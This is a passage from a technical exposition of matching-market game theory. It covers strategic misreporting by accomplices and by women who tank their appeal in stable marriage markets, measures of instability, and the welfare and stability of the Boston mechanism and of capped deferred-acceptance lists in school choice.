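Where every man is strategic, the sharper bound reduces to n²/|P|, and Hosseini and colleagues use a second five-by-five market to show that this bound can be exact. The market differs from the first only in man 3's true order, which is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and woman 2's, which is 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Every pair is strategic except man 3's pairs with women 1 and 2, so |P| is 23. Man 3 again reports 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, which produces the same matching as his first lie in the earlier market.

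The preference table confirms the example. Man 3 prefers women 1 and 2 to woman 3, and both women prefer him to their partners, so he forms a blocking pair with each of them. There are no other blocking pairs, because men 1 and 2 have their first choices, and men 4 and 5 each want only a woman who already has her first choice.

The lists are also an equilibrium. Women 3, 4 and 5 have their first choices and need no help. Women 1 and 2 could use help only from men 1, 2, 4 or 5. Men 1 and 2 must keep their present partners to avoid a loss, and man 3 stays with woman 3, so no better man is available to either woman. Proposals from men 4 and 5 do not help, since women 1 and 2 rank both below their present partners. The ratio is therefore 25/23.

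| Market of five men and five women | Strategic men | Strategic pairs | n²/\|P\| | Sharper bound | Equilibrium described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, man 3 helps woman 4 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| Identical rankings, man 1 helps woman 5 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Second example, all pairs but two | 5 | 23 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The bounds imply that, for a fixed set of strategic men, the guarantee improves as the men become willing to help more women. If every man is willing to help every woman, every equilibrium is stable. Being willing to help more women gives a man a reason to repair the damage from his earlier lies.

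### One man helping several women

That reasoning depends on the man serving each woman separately. *Two for One & One for All* (2022) introduced the case where a man misreports to benefit all the women at once. His best lie then may not be to promote a single woman. In the one-for-many game of Hosseini and colleagues, each strategic man has a set of women he wants to help, and he changes his list only if at least one of them gains and neither he nor any of them loses.

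Any change that meets this test is also allowed in an accomplice game where he forms a strategic pair with each woman in his set, so any equilibrium of that accomplice game is also an equilibrium of the one-for-many game. Push-up moves still lead to a stable equilibrium, and the price of stability is still 1.

The bound on the price of anarchy does not carry over, as a small market constructed for this purpose shows. Two men and two women all rank the other side in the order 1, 2, and both men want to help both women. Man 1 reports woman 2 first, so he gets her and man 2 gets woman 1. If man 1 reported truthfully, he and woman 1 would both gain, but woman 2 would lose her first choice, so he keeps his false report. Man 2 can't change the matching. The reported lists therefore form an equilibrium, but one of the four man-woman pairs blocks the resulting matching, giving a ratio of 4/3. In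 the accomplice game with all four pairs strategic, the price of anarchy is 1.

### Who gains in simulated markets

Hosseini and colleagues simulated accomplice games and games in which women lie for themselves. They measured how many places partners moved on people's true preference lists between honest reporting and the equilibrium that the dynamics reached. The first set of simulations used uniformly random preferences, with 500 markets at each size from 5 to 50 people per side, in steps of five.

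Even the larger markets reached equilibrium in few moves, and the accomplice game took fewer than the game in which the women lied for themselves. In both games, the women's average gain and the men's average loss grew with the size of the market. The men lost more places than the women gained, and the gap widened as markets grew.

Hosseini and colleagues call this surprising, and it is hard to reconcile with theory. In a uniformly random market the two sides are interchangeable, so moving from the men's favourite stable matching to the women's should, on average, help the women exactly as much as it hurts the men. A stable matching in between should have higher total welfare. In large random markets with n men and n women, an average rank of k for the women goes with one of about n/k for the men, so if n is 50 and the women's average improves from 10 to 8, the men's should worsen only from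 5 to 6.25. This rule may be inaccurate in markets this small, but it implies that total welfare should rise, and the result needs replicating before anyone concludes that accomplices lower welfare.

The second set had 30 people on each side and varied how closely people's rankings agreed. It used Mallows' model, which starts from a central ranking and multiplies a list's probability by a number φ, between 0 and 1, for each pair of names the list puts in the opposite order. If φ is 0, everyone has the central ranking, and if φ is 1, all lists are equally likely. Hosseini and colleagues varied φ separately for men and women from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, again with 500 markets for each combination.

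In the accomplice game, the women's average gain rose as either side's preferences became more varied. This fits the theory, since a market where one side agrees completely has only one stable matching, so push-up moves cannot change anything. When the women lied for themselves, their average gain was largest if the two sides had similar levels of agreement. The woman who gained the most did best when the men largely agreed and the women did not.

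When preferences on both sides were highly correlated, the women gained considerably more by lying for themselves than by using accomplices. In the 2020 experiments with a single manipulation, accomplices were instead useful more often and brought the women better partners. But an accomplice in those experiments could accept a worse partner for himself, and the women could not respond to one another.

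### What a count of blocking pairs hides

A ratio such as 1.19 can reflect a substantial difference, because the ratio varies over a narrow range. In *Instability of matchings in decentralized markets with various preference structures*, Eriksson and Häggström calculated the expected share of pairs that would block a randomly chosen matching. In a large market, this share is 1/4 if everyone on each side has the same ranking, and also if preferences are uniformly random. It is 1/3 if each man and woman rank each other equally highly, and 1/6 if people most like those who like them least. For all other patterns of preferences, the share lies between 1/6 and 1/3.

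A random matching in a large market therefore has a stability ratio of only about 4/3 in the two middle cases, and between 6/5 and 3/2 across all cases. In the five-by-five market with identical rankings, a random matching has five blocking pairs on average. The equilibrium where man 1 sacrifices himself has four, for a ratio of 1.19, so it is barely more stable than a random matching.

Eriksson and Häggström nevertheless defend counting blocking pairs, because the share of man-woman pairs that are blocking is the probability that a randomly chosen man and woman would prefer each other to their partners. Counting the people in blocking pairs would miss how many alternatives each person has, and someone with many is more likely to discover one. To compare markets with different kinds of preferences, they suggest reporting the proportion of all possible matchings that have fewer blocking pairs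 than the matching being assessed.

Biermann (2011) objects in *A measure to compare matchings in marriage markets* that the number of blocking pairs often does not reflect how many people will change partners or how satisfied they are. The count can exaggerate the problem. For example, man 1 above belongs to all four blocking pairs but can leave with only one woman, and the other three can work out that he would choose woman 1.

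The count can also hide a problem. Suppose man i is matched with woman i, for i from 1 to n, and every man except man 1 has his first choice. Man 1 prefers woman 2 to woman 1. Every other man i ranks woman i + 1 second, except man n, who ranks woman 1 second. Each woman i ranks man i − 1 first and man i second, except woman 1, who ranks man n first and man 1 second.

Only man 1 and woman 2 block this matching. With 100 people on each side, the stability ratio is 10,000/9,999, or 1.0001. But if man 1 and woman 2 pair off, man 2 is left alone and proposes to woman 3, who leaves man 3 for him. Man 3 then proposes to woman 4, and so on until man 100 proposes to woman 1. This produces the only stable matching, in which everyone has a new partner.

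The "divorce distance" that Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues (2014) use in *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* would detect this. It is the smallest number of couples who must part to make a matching stable. In the market just described, the distance is 100, though there is one blocking pair. After man 3's first lie in the five-by-five market, the distance is 2, because men 1 and 2 have to swap partners. The blocking pair, man 3 and woman 1, do not end up together.

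Other measures conflict as well. *A Minimax Perspective on Almost-Stable Matchings* (2026) shows that the matching with the fewest blocking pairs may not be the one with the fewest people in blocking pairs. Limiting the number of blocking pairs that any one person belongs to is a third goal.

The practical effect of a single blocking pair depends on what happens after the clearing house announces the matching. If blocking pairs form one at a time at random, the market is certain to reach a stable matching eventually. But *Fragile Stable Matchings* (2024) finds that a market that starts very close to stability can first move far away from it. However, when laboratory subjects found partners without a clearing house in *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching* (2024), most unstable outcomes had only one or two separate blocking pairs, and most people in those markets lost very little.

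### Making oneself less attractive

An accomplice changes his list because a woman asks him to, but she may be able to get the same change without asking, by making herself less appealing to him. In *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets*, Bailey (2026) studies what he calls tanking, where agents deliberately lower their position in other people's rankings while keeping their own lists honest.

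In the two-by-two market, woman 1 could be cold to man 1 until he prefers woman 2. She would then get man 2, just as she would by truncating her list or using man 1 as an accomplice. Requiring complete lists would prevent her from truncating, but she could still make herself less appealing to man 1.

Man 1 has dropped from his first choice to his second under his original preferences, but he has his first choice under the preferences he holds after changing his mind, so whether he has lost anything depends on which set is used. Bailey analyses both interpretations and calls the original preferences sincere. The prices below use the sincere preferences because any matching that DA produces is stable under the altered ones.

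People sometimes try to look worse than they are. Bailey cites experiments by Robin Kowalski and Mark Leary in which subjects presented themselves unfavourably when seeming well adjusted would have led to an onerous task. Thomas Becker and Scott Martin collected accounts from 162 people of employees trying to look bad at work, some to avoid a transfer or a promotion. Hospitals could use interviews to make themselves look worse to applicants, who often name the interview day as a consideration when they rank programmes. Bailey does not claim that any hospital has done so.

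The safest way to tank is with a cutoff. A woman picks a man t who is her partner in some stable matching, and makes herself the last choice of every man she likes less than t. Bailey proves that the stable matchings are then exactly the original stable matchings that give her t or someone better. Cutting her own list just below t has the same effect.

1. Every old stable matching that gives her t or better remains stable. Only men she likes less than t have changed their lists, none of them is her partner, and they now want her less than before, so no new blocking pair appears.
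2. No stable matching now gives her a man below t. If one did, DA would also give her such a man, because men-proposing DA gives each woman her worst stable partner. He ranks her last. But a matching that pairs her with t is still stable and gives him another woman, whom he must prefer. DA would then not have given him his best stable partner, which is a contradiction.
3. No matching becomes stable that was unstable before. Restoring her old position could only create a blocking pair between her and a man below t, and she prefers her partner to all of those men.

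If she sets the cutoff at her best stable partner, she is sure to get him, and no form of tanking can do better. Suppose some tanking got her a man she prefers to her best stable partner. If the men go back to their original lists and she ranks this man first, the matching that tanking produced is still stable, because any new blocking pair would have to include her, and she already has her reported favourite. Women-proposing DA would therefore give her this man. She would then have gained as a proposer by lying about her own preferences, which is impossible.

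Men can't gain by tanking when they propose, since they already get their best stable partners. If only the women tank, and they use only cutoffs, every equilibrium gives the women's favourite stable matching. If both sides may use cutoffs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the sincerely stable matchings. The stability ratio is 1 in both cases.

### When tanking makes the market unstable

The guarantee fails once women may lower themselves with any men they like. Bailey's example has three men and three women.

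| Man | His sincere list | Woman | Her list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

When the men propose, every man gets his first choice and every woman her last. Woman 2 then makes herself less attractive to men 2 and 3, so that man 2 ranks her below woman 1 and man 3 ranks her below woman 3. Men 2 and 3 now both propose to woman 1, who rejects man 3. He then proposes to woman 3 and displaces man 1, who proposes to woman 2. Woman 2 ends up with man 1, her second choice, instead of man 2, and the other two women also get partners they prefer.

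But woman 2 and man 3 block this matching under their sincere preferences. He is her first choice, and he preferred her to woman 3 until she lowered her appeal to him. With one blocking pair out of nine, the stability ratio is 9/8. Women-proposing DA gives the same matching, so it is the only stable one under the altered lists. Each woman therefore already has her best stable partner, so no further tanking can help anyone and the market is in equilibrium.

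Woman 2 has lowered her appeal to more men than she needed to. If she had lowered it only to man 2, men 2 and 3 would still have competed for woman 1, but man 3 would then have gone to woman 2 and stayed. She would have had her first choice in a sincerely stable matching. The outcome is still an equilibrium because Bailey's game only allows women to lower their appeal further. If woman 2 could restore her appeal to man 3, she would, and the blocking pair would disappear.

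In general, the altered lists are an equilibrium exactly when they have only one stable matching, because otherwise some woman could gain by cutting her list short. To make a chosen matching the equilibrium outcome, the women can try to lower their own appeal until each man ranks his assigned partner first. DA then returns that matching immediately, but the lists are an equilibrium only if they have no other stable matching.

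The number of outcomes the women can support in this way depends on how much they agree. If each woman has a different first choice, the matching that gives every woman her favourite is stable whatever the men's preferences, so it is the only equilibrium outcome. If all the women rank the men identically, there is always exactly one stable matching, and each of the n! ways of pairing everyone is an equilibrium outcome. Bailey also shows that a matching is an equilibrium outcome whenever no other matching would help some women without harming others.

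The price of stability for blocking pairs is still 1, because the women's favourite sincerely stable matching is always among the outcomes. The price of anarchy can be much higher. Bailey does not calculate it, but we derive its exact value below for the case where both sides have identical rankings.

Number the people on each side from best to worst, and consider the reversed matching, which pairs man i with woman n + 1 − i, so that the best man gets the worst woman. Man i prefers woman j to his partner if j is less than n + 1 − i. Woman j prefers him to hers if i is less than n + 1 − j. Both conditions amount to i + j ≤ n. Man 1 therefore blocks with n − 1 women, man 2 with n − 2, and so on, which makes n(n − 1)/2 blocking pairs in all. The stability ratio is

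n² ÷ (n² − n(n − 1)/2) = 2n/(n + 1)

With three people on each side this is 1.5, with ten it is about 1.82, and it approaches 2 as the market grows.

No matching has more blocking pairs than the reversed matching. When a man and a woman block, he is better than her partner and she is better than his, so each blocking pair corresponds to two couples in which the better man is matched with the worse woman. There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose two couples, and in the reversed matching the better man has the worse woman in every case. The price of anarchy in this market is therefore exactly 2n/(n + 1).

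In a large market, almost half of all pairs block the reversed matching, about twice as many as block a random matching. But if everyone also agrees on the value of each partner, no welfare is lost, because all matchings that leave nobody single then have the same welfare.

With identical rankings there is only one sincerely stable matching, so honest behaviour is already an equilibrium and no woman can gain by lowering her own appeal. To bring about the reversed matching, the best woman would have to make herself unattractive to every man but the worst, even though she would gain nothing.

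Requiring every act of tanking to benefit the woman who does it rules out the reversed matching, but not the unstable equilibrium in the three-by-three market, which woman 2 reached in a single profitable step. The requirement also guarantees that the process ends. When one woman gains by tanking, no other woman loses, so each step improves the sum of the women's ranks and there can be at most n(n − 1) steps. Bailey leaves open which equilibria profitable tanking can reach and how often they are unstable.

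## School choice under the Boston mechanism and under short preference lists

In school choice, usually only families can misreport. Schools don't submit preferences, because the district ranks each school's applicants by fixed rules, which may favour children who live nearby or have a sibling there. Welfare therefore counts only the students' values. A student and a school block a matching if the student prefers that school to her own place and the school has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. Ergin and Sönmez (2003), in *Games of School Choice among Boston Students*, note that such a student could take legal action against the district.

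Student-proposing DA is strategy-proof in school choice. But many districts have used a different procedure, and others use DA but limit how many schools a family may list. Under either practice, a family that reports its preferences honestly can end up with a worse school than if it had misreported them.

### The Boston mechanism

The Boston mechanism, or immediate acceptance, differs from DA in that every acceptance is final.

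1. Every student applies to the first school on her list. Each school admits its applicants in priority order until it is full.
2. Every student without a place applies to the second school on her list. Schools with seats left admit these applicants in priority order, and full schools reject them all.
3. The rounds continue down the lists until everyone has a place.

Boston used this procedure until 2005, and Ergin and Sönmez list Cambridge, Minneapolis and Seattle among the other districts with a version of it. The main risk is that a student who ranks a school second loses her priority there to everyone who ranks it first. Ergin and Sönmez show this in an example with three students and three schools that have one seat each.

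| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1's value | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Student 2's value | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Student 3's value | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Priority order of students | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |

When students list their preferences honestly, students 1 and 3 apply to school A, which admits student 3, and student 2 gets school B. Student 1 then applies to school B, where he has the highest priority, but the seat is already taken, so he ends up at school C. Welfare is 4, the highest possible in this market.

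Student 1 can secure school B by ranking it first. Student 2 would then lose her seat at B, find A full and go to C. Her best response is to rank A first, because she has the highest priority there. This moves student 3 from A to C. Students 1 and 2 now have their second choices, student 3 has his last, and welfare is 2. No student can gain by changing only their own list, since the students at A and B each ranked their school first and have the highest priority there.

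Ergin and Sönmez check all 216 combinations of lists and find that every equilibrium has this outcome. The price of anarchy, the price of stability and the truthful comparison are therefore all 4/2 = 2. The loss under the Boston mechanism comes entirely from misreporting. DA with honest lists produces the same matching, also worth 2, so its loss comes from how it treats those lists.

Misreporting has the opposite effect on blocking pairs. Student 1 and school B form a blocking pair in the honest Boston outcome, which gives a stability ratio of 9/8, while the equilibrium has no blocking pairs.

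### The equilibrium outcomes are the stable matchings

Ergin and Sönmez (2006) proved that if priorities are strict and every student knows all the preferences and priorities, the equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are exactly the matchings that are stable under the true preferences.

To see that every equilibrium outcome is stable, suppose a student and a school block an equilibrium outcome. She can't have ranked the school first, because it would have admitted her. If she moves it to the top of her list, its other first-round applicants stay the same. In the original first round, the school either had seats left or gave at least one to someone with lower priority than hers, so she now gets a seat. The original lists were therefore not an equilibrium.

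For the converse, take any stable matching and let every student rank her school in that matching first. Everyone gets a place in the first round. If a student prefers another school, stability implies that that school is full of students with higher priority than she has. They all ranked it first, so she can't get in, whatever ranking she submits.

The first half of the proof fails for DA because a student who moves a school to the top of her list may get a seat there and then lose it through a chain of rejections. Under the Boston mechanism, a student keeps any seat she gets. Haeringer and Klijn (2008), in *Constrained School Choice*, trace the first description of the mechanism to Alcalde's "now-or-never" procedure.

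The stability ratio is thus 1 at every equilibrium. When students report truthfully, deferred acceptance (DA) gives each student the best place she has in any stable matching, so no student does better in a Boston equilibrium. Ergin and Sönmez concluded that districts would gain by switching from Boston to DA.

However, stability does not limit the welfare loss. If first choices in the three-student market are worth V instead of 2, honest lists give a welfare of 2V, while every equilibrium still gives 2. The price of anarchy and the price of stability then both equal V, which can be arbitrarily large.

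Students can also end up in a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. Suppose two students have different first choices, and each has higher priority at the other's first choice. If both report honestly, each gets her first choice, and this is an equilibrium. But if each ranks her second choice first, both get their second choices, and neither can get her first choice by changing only her own list. If first choices are worth 10 and second choices 1, the price of anarchy is 10 and the price of stability is 1.

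A district would have trouble seeing this in its own statistics, because in the equilibria constructed for the proof, every student gets the school she ranked first, however little she likes it. Ergin and Sönmez cite reports that 74% of Boston's sixth graders in 1991, and more than 80% of students in Minneapolis in 1993–94, got their first choice. These figures are based on submitted lists, and Minneapolis officials were advising parents to make their second and third choices "realistic".

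The theorem extends to districts that reserve seats for different groups of students, if the definition of stability takes the quotas into account. It is less robust when schools also act strategically. According to *Strategic Schools under the Boston Mechanism Revisited* (Bó and Heller, 2016), Ergin and Sönmez's results for that case hold only if schools find every student acceptable and students do not see the schools' rankings in advance.

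### Honest and strategic play in large markets

When students report honestly, the Boston mechanism, unlike DA, always produces a matching in which no student can be made better off without making another worse off. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (Ortega, 2026) studies the size of this advantage in a market of n students and n one-seat schools, where students' lists are uniformly random and priorities are arbitrary. The advantage becomes negligible as n grows, because the average rank of a student's school on her own list grows like log n under both mechanisms and the ratio of the two averages tends to 1.

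This is surprising because the Boston mechanism starts so well. In the first round, a school receives no application with probability about 1/e, or 37%, so about 63% of schools admit a student who ranked them first. Later rounds are slower. If a share ω of students is unplaced, the same share of schools is empty, and each empty school stays empty through the next round with probability about e^(−ω). The unplaced share therefore falls from 1 to 0.37, then to 0.25, and is roughly 1/k by the start of round k. The average rank is the sum of the shares of students who reach each round, which is roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about log n.

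That calculation is only a heuristic, because a tiny group of students with very low-ranked places could dominate the average. Ortega's proof instead uses the number of applications. A student who gets her rth choice has made r applications, so the average rank is the total number of applications divided by n. Once every school has received an application, all seats are filled and only the current round remains to be finished. If students picked schools at random, with repeats allowed, this would take about n log n applications, the number of random coupons a collector needs to complete a set of n.

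Students never apply to the same school twice, which could reduce the number of applications, but Ortega shows that the reduction is negligible. If all but about (log n)² schools receive an application within the first 2n/log n rounds, each student has tried only a small fraction of the schools by then, so repeats would have been rare anyway. If more schools than that have received no application, at least (log n)² students must have applied in every one of those rounds, which already makes about 2n log n applications.

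Convergence is slow, though. Ortega simulated 500 markets at each of several sizes, and with n = 10,000 the average rank was 8.44 under the Boston mechanism and 9.74 under DA. This 13% improvement could matter to a real district, even if it vanishes in the limit. When m schools have q seats each, both averages grow like (log m)/q.

*A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (Ortega 2025, accepted at *Social Choice and Welfare*) applies Ergin and Sönmez's theorem to markets with random preferences and priorities. Since equilibrium outcomes are stable, no equilibrium gives more students their first choice than honest DA does. Under DA each school receives about log n applications, so only about one student in log n gets her first choice. As the market grows, the share of students who get their first choice under the Boston mechanism therefore falls from 63% under honest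 play towards zero in every equilibrium.

As in Kupfer's random markets, the average rank is of order log n in the best equilibrium for students and n/log n in the worst. For n = 1,000, these formulas would put the average student at about her 7th choice in the best equilibrium and her 145th in the worst. For n = 10,000, the simulations allow a more precise comparison because the best equilibrium is the honest DA outcome.

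| Boston mechanism, n = 10,000 | Average rank | Multiple of honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest lists | 8.44 | 1 |
| Best equilibrium | 9.74 | 1.15 |
| Worst equilibrium (from n/log n) | about 1,090 | about 130 |

Students reach the worst equilibrium only if they coordinate very badly. If every student ranked first the school she gets in the students' favourite stable matching, they would all get those schools immediately, and no student would be worse off. Ortega knows of no refinement of Nash equilibrium that selects only the best or only the worst stable matching. When students outnumber seats, it matters much less which equilibrium they reach, because all the stable matchings, including the one DA produces when students report truthfully, are about as bad for students as the worst one.

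A student in such an equilibrium also needs to know thousands of other lists and priorities. If she knows only her own preferences and has no reason to expect one school to be more popular than another, she can't improve her chances by reordering her list. In *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle show that truthful reporting can then be an equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, and that students can do better than under DA. Ortega's simulated markets are symmetric in this way, so with private information the figure of 8.44 is an equilibrium average, and the 13% advantage over DA remains when students act strategically.

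### When a lottery breaks the ties

Real districts rarely have strict priorities. Many students fall into the same priority class, and a lottery separates them, often after families have submitted their lists. Families also tend to want the same schools. In Boston's 2007–08 round for ninth grade, only 8 of the 26 schools had more first-choice applicants than seats. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, calculated that there would have been about 22 such schools if students had picked their first choices at random.

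If all students rank the schools in the same order, DA with a lottery ignores how strongly each student cares about the differences between schools. The Boston mechanism makes students reveal some of this intensity, because a student who ranks a popular school first risks losing her second choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues (2011) give an example with three one-seat schools and no priorities.

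| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under DA, everyone lists A, B, C and has an equal chance of each school. Each student's expected value is 1/3, so expected welfare is 1.

Under the Boston mechanism, student 3 does better by ranking school B first, which guarantees her a seat there worth 0.4. Students 1 and 2 still rank school A first. Each has a half chance of getting A and otherwise goes to C, for an expected value of 0.4. This is the only equilibrium, and every student prefers it to the DA outcome. Its expected welfare is 1.2, the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. Truthful lists would give an expected welfare of 1, as they do under DA, which is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, of the optimum.

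Ergin and Sönmez assume that students know their priorities before they choose their lists, so this result does not contradict their theorem. The theorem would apply if the district drew the lottery and published the numbers first. With identical rankings, each draw has only one stable matching, and averaging over the draws gives every student 1/3 again. The gain depends on student 3 not knowing whether she would have won the seat at school A.

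Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues extend the result to any number of students who rank the schools identically, have no priorities and know only the distribution of one another's values. In any equilibrium where students with the same values behave alike, every student does at least as well as under DA.

The proof uses an imitation strategy. A student can draw a set of values at random from the known distribution and submit the list that someone with those values would submit. Her chance of getting each school then equals the average student's chance, which is also her chance under the DA lottery. Her equilibrium list must be at least as good for her as imitation, and therefore at least as good as DA.

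Miralles (2009), in *School Choice*, similarly finds that when a very large population of fully informed students without priorities ranks the schools identically, any mechanism that treats students anonymously leaves every student at least as well off as DA does. He also shows that the Boston mechanism resembles a market in which students spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances at schools. In his simulations, with four to six schools of 20 to 40 seats, the Boston mechanism had higher expected welfare than DA in every setting. Its advantage grew as parents' valuations became more alike and shrank as students placed more value on the schools where they had priority. Ortega notes that estimates from real districts also suggest that switching to DA can lower welfare.

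### Neighbourhood priorities

The claim that nobody loses can fail when schools use neighbourhood priorities. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give an example in which one student does worse under the Boston mechanism. Each of three schools has two seats and two local students, only one of whom lives close enough to have priority. The version below changes the values of the two students near school A from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.80 and 0.20. With the original values, the student without priority would gain by ranking school B first, so the paper's lists would not be an equilibrium.

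| Student | Values of A, B, C | Expected value under DA | Under Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near A, with priority | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Near A, without | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| Near B, with priority | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.470 | 0.475 |
| Near B, without | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.245 | 0.450 |
| Near C, with priority | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.285 | 0.292 |
| Near C, without | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.285 | 0.292 |
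| Total | | 2.305 | 2.525 |

In the Boston equilibrium, the student near B without priority ranks B first, and the other five are honest. One fewer student competes for the open seat at A, so each remaining competitor's chance of getting it rises from 1/5 to 1/4. This helps both students from the neighbourhood with the worst school. But it leaves less room at B for anyone who misses out on A, and for the student near A without priority, this outweighs the better chance at A.

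Troyan (2012) shows in *Comparing School Choice Mechanisms by Interim and Ex-Ante Welfare* that priorities undermine the earlier results in general when one compares the mechanisms after students learn their own values and priorities. The Boston mechanism regains part of its advantage in expected welfare before students know either. The total in the table also rises, by about 10%, although one student is worse off.

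### Students who do not strategise

A family that honestly lists its favourite schools may get a worse school as a result. Suppose student 1 in the first example always reports honestly, while students 2 and 3 choose their lists strategically. Student 2 can now safely rank school B first, because student 1 won't. Student 3 gets school A, and student 1 goes to school C.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Total |
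|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all strategic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Boston, student 1 always honest | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Honest DA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Students 2 and 3 get their first choices without having to lie, because student 1 does not misreport his preferences to secure school B. His honesty lowers his own utility by 1 and raises the others' combined utility by 3, so replacing the Boston mechanism with DA would protect him but halve total welfare.

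Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez analysed this conflict in 2008. As Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues recount, with strict priorities and complete information, an honest student in effect ranks behind every strategic student at all schools except her first choice. Strategic students do at least as well in the best Boston equilibrium as under DA. None of them gains when an honest student learns to strategise, so they have an interest in keeping others honest.

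With lotteries and private information, strategic students can help honest ones. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues double the lottery example, so that each school has two seats and each type includes one honest and one strategic student. The strategic student of type 3 takes a seat at school B, leaving five students to compete for the two seats at A. Each of the five gets A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.2. Honest students of types 1 and 2 have an expected utility of 0.36, more than the 1/3 they would get under DA. The honest student of type 3 has an expected utility of 0.32, slightly less than under DA, while the strategic student of type 3 gets 0.4.

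No simple rule about which students do better under the Boston mechanism than under DA seems likely to hold across districts. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) prove that in large random markets with coarse priorities, many honest students prefer the Boston mechanism and many others prefer DA. The same is true of strategic students.

Miralles cites evidence that in 2001 more than 35% of Boston parents made the mistake of listing as their second choice a school that filled up in the first round. Their second application was bound to fail, and by the third round other schools could have filled up too. This is easy to fix by deleting full schools from the remaining lists after each round, as Miralles proposes. In his simulations this effectively protected honest students, and it makes no difference if everyone is strategic.

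### A cap on list length

Students have no reason to misreport under DA only if they can list every school they would accept. Haeringer and Klijn report that New York families could list up to 12 of about 500 programmes, and that college applicants could list up to 8 programmes in Spain and 4 in Hungary. A cap does not affect students who can fit every school they would accept on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009) report in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* that 72% to 80% of New York applicants listed fewer than 12 programmes.

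The others can now lose by reporting honestly. Suppose the three students in the first example use DA but may list only two schools, and each prefers any school to none. If they honestly list their top two, school A first keeps student 3 and rejects student 1. Student 1 then displaces student 2 at B, and student 2 displaces student 3 at A. Student 3 applies to B, is rejected, and has no schools left on his list, so he is unassigned even though the seat at school C is empty. He would have had a seat if he had used one of his two entries for C.

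The difficult decision for a student is which schools to leave out. Once she has chosen which to include, she can do no better than rank them in her true order. DA treats her as if she found only those schools acceptable, and a student with those preferences does best by reporting them truthfully.

Haeringer and Klijn show that equilibria can be unstable when the length of preference lists is capped. In their example, three schools have one seat each, and students may list two schools.

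| Student | True order | Submitted list | School | Priority order of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B | A, C | A | 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | C, A, B | A, B | B | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | C, B, A | C, A | C | 1, 2, 3 |

Students 1 and 3 get their first choices, A and C, and student 2 gets her last choice, B. Student 2 and school C block this matching, because she prefers C to B and has higher priority there than student 3. But listing C would not get her in, because she would displace student 3, who would displace student 1 at A, who would then displace her at C. No student can gain by changing only her own list, so the lists are an equilibrium.

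One of the nine pairs blocks, which gives a stability ratio of 9/8, or 1.125. This is also the price of anarchy for this market. Student 1 has the highest priority at C, and student 3 has it at A and B, so each can guarantee at least a second choice. Haeringer and Klijn prove that in equilibrium no student prefers an empty seat to her own place. Only three matchings meet these conditions, and none has more than one blocking pair. The price of stability is 1, because one of the three is stable.

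This equilibrium depends on a mistake by student 3, who lists his last choice as a backup although he is certain of a place at B. If he listed B instead, student 2 could apply to C and keep a place there. But the problem can arise even without such mistakes. In another example from Haeringer and Klijn, four students compete for three seats and all honestly list their top two schools.

| Student | True order | School | Priority order of students |
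|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | C, A, B | C | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 4 | A, B, C | | |

The first three students get their first choices, and student 4 has no place. He and school C block the matching, so the stability ratio is 12/11, or about 1.09. If he applied to C, he would displace student 3 and start a chain of displacements through A and B that ends with student 2 displacing him at C. He would still have no place, and the other three would drop to their second choices. The lists are even a strong equilibrium, since the other three already have their first choices.

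With complete honest lists, student 4 makes that fruitless application. If first choices are worth 2, second choices 1 and anything else 0, total welfare is 3 under honest DA without a cap and 6 in the unstable equilibrium. Haeringer and Klijn prove that whenever honest shortened lists form an equilibrium, every student does at least as well as under honest DA without a cap. Welfare may therefore be higher in such an equilibrium even if it has a blocking pair.

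### Which priorities keep equilibria stable

Raising the cap on list length does not remove unstable equilibria. Haeringer and Klijn prove that any equilibrium under one cap is still an equilibrium under a longer one. If a student could get a better school with a longer list, she could also get it by listing only that school, which the shorter cap already allowed. DA therefore has the unstable equilibria above even without a cap, but honesty is then a best response to anything the others do, so nobody needs to work out an equilibrium.

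When students can list only one school, DA is identical to the Boston mechanism because both end after a single round. The equilibrium outcomes are then exactly the stable matchings. Every stable matching is therefore an equilibrium outcome under any cap, so the price of stability for blocking pairs is always 1.

For caps of two or more, stability depends on the priorities. The condition, which Haluk Ergin introduced in 2002, rules out a particular kind of cycle. With one seat per school, a cycle consists of two schools and three students i, j and l such that

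- the first school ranks i above j and j above l;
- the second school ranks l above i.

When schools have more than one seat, a cycle also requires enough other high-priority students to fill all but one seat at each school. Haeringer and Klijn prove that every equilibrium is stable, whatever the students' preferences, if and only if the priorities contain no cycle.

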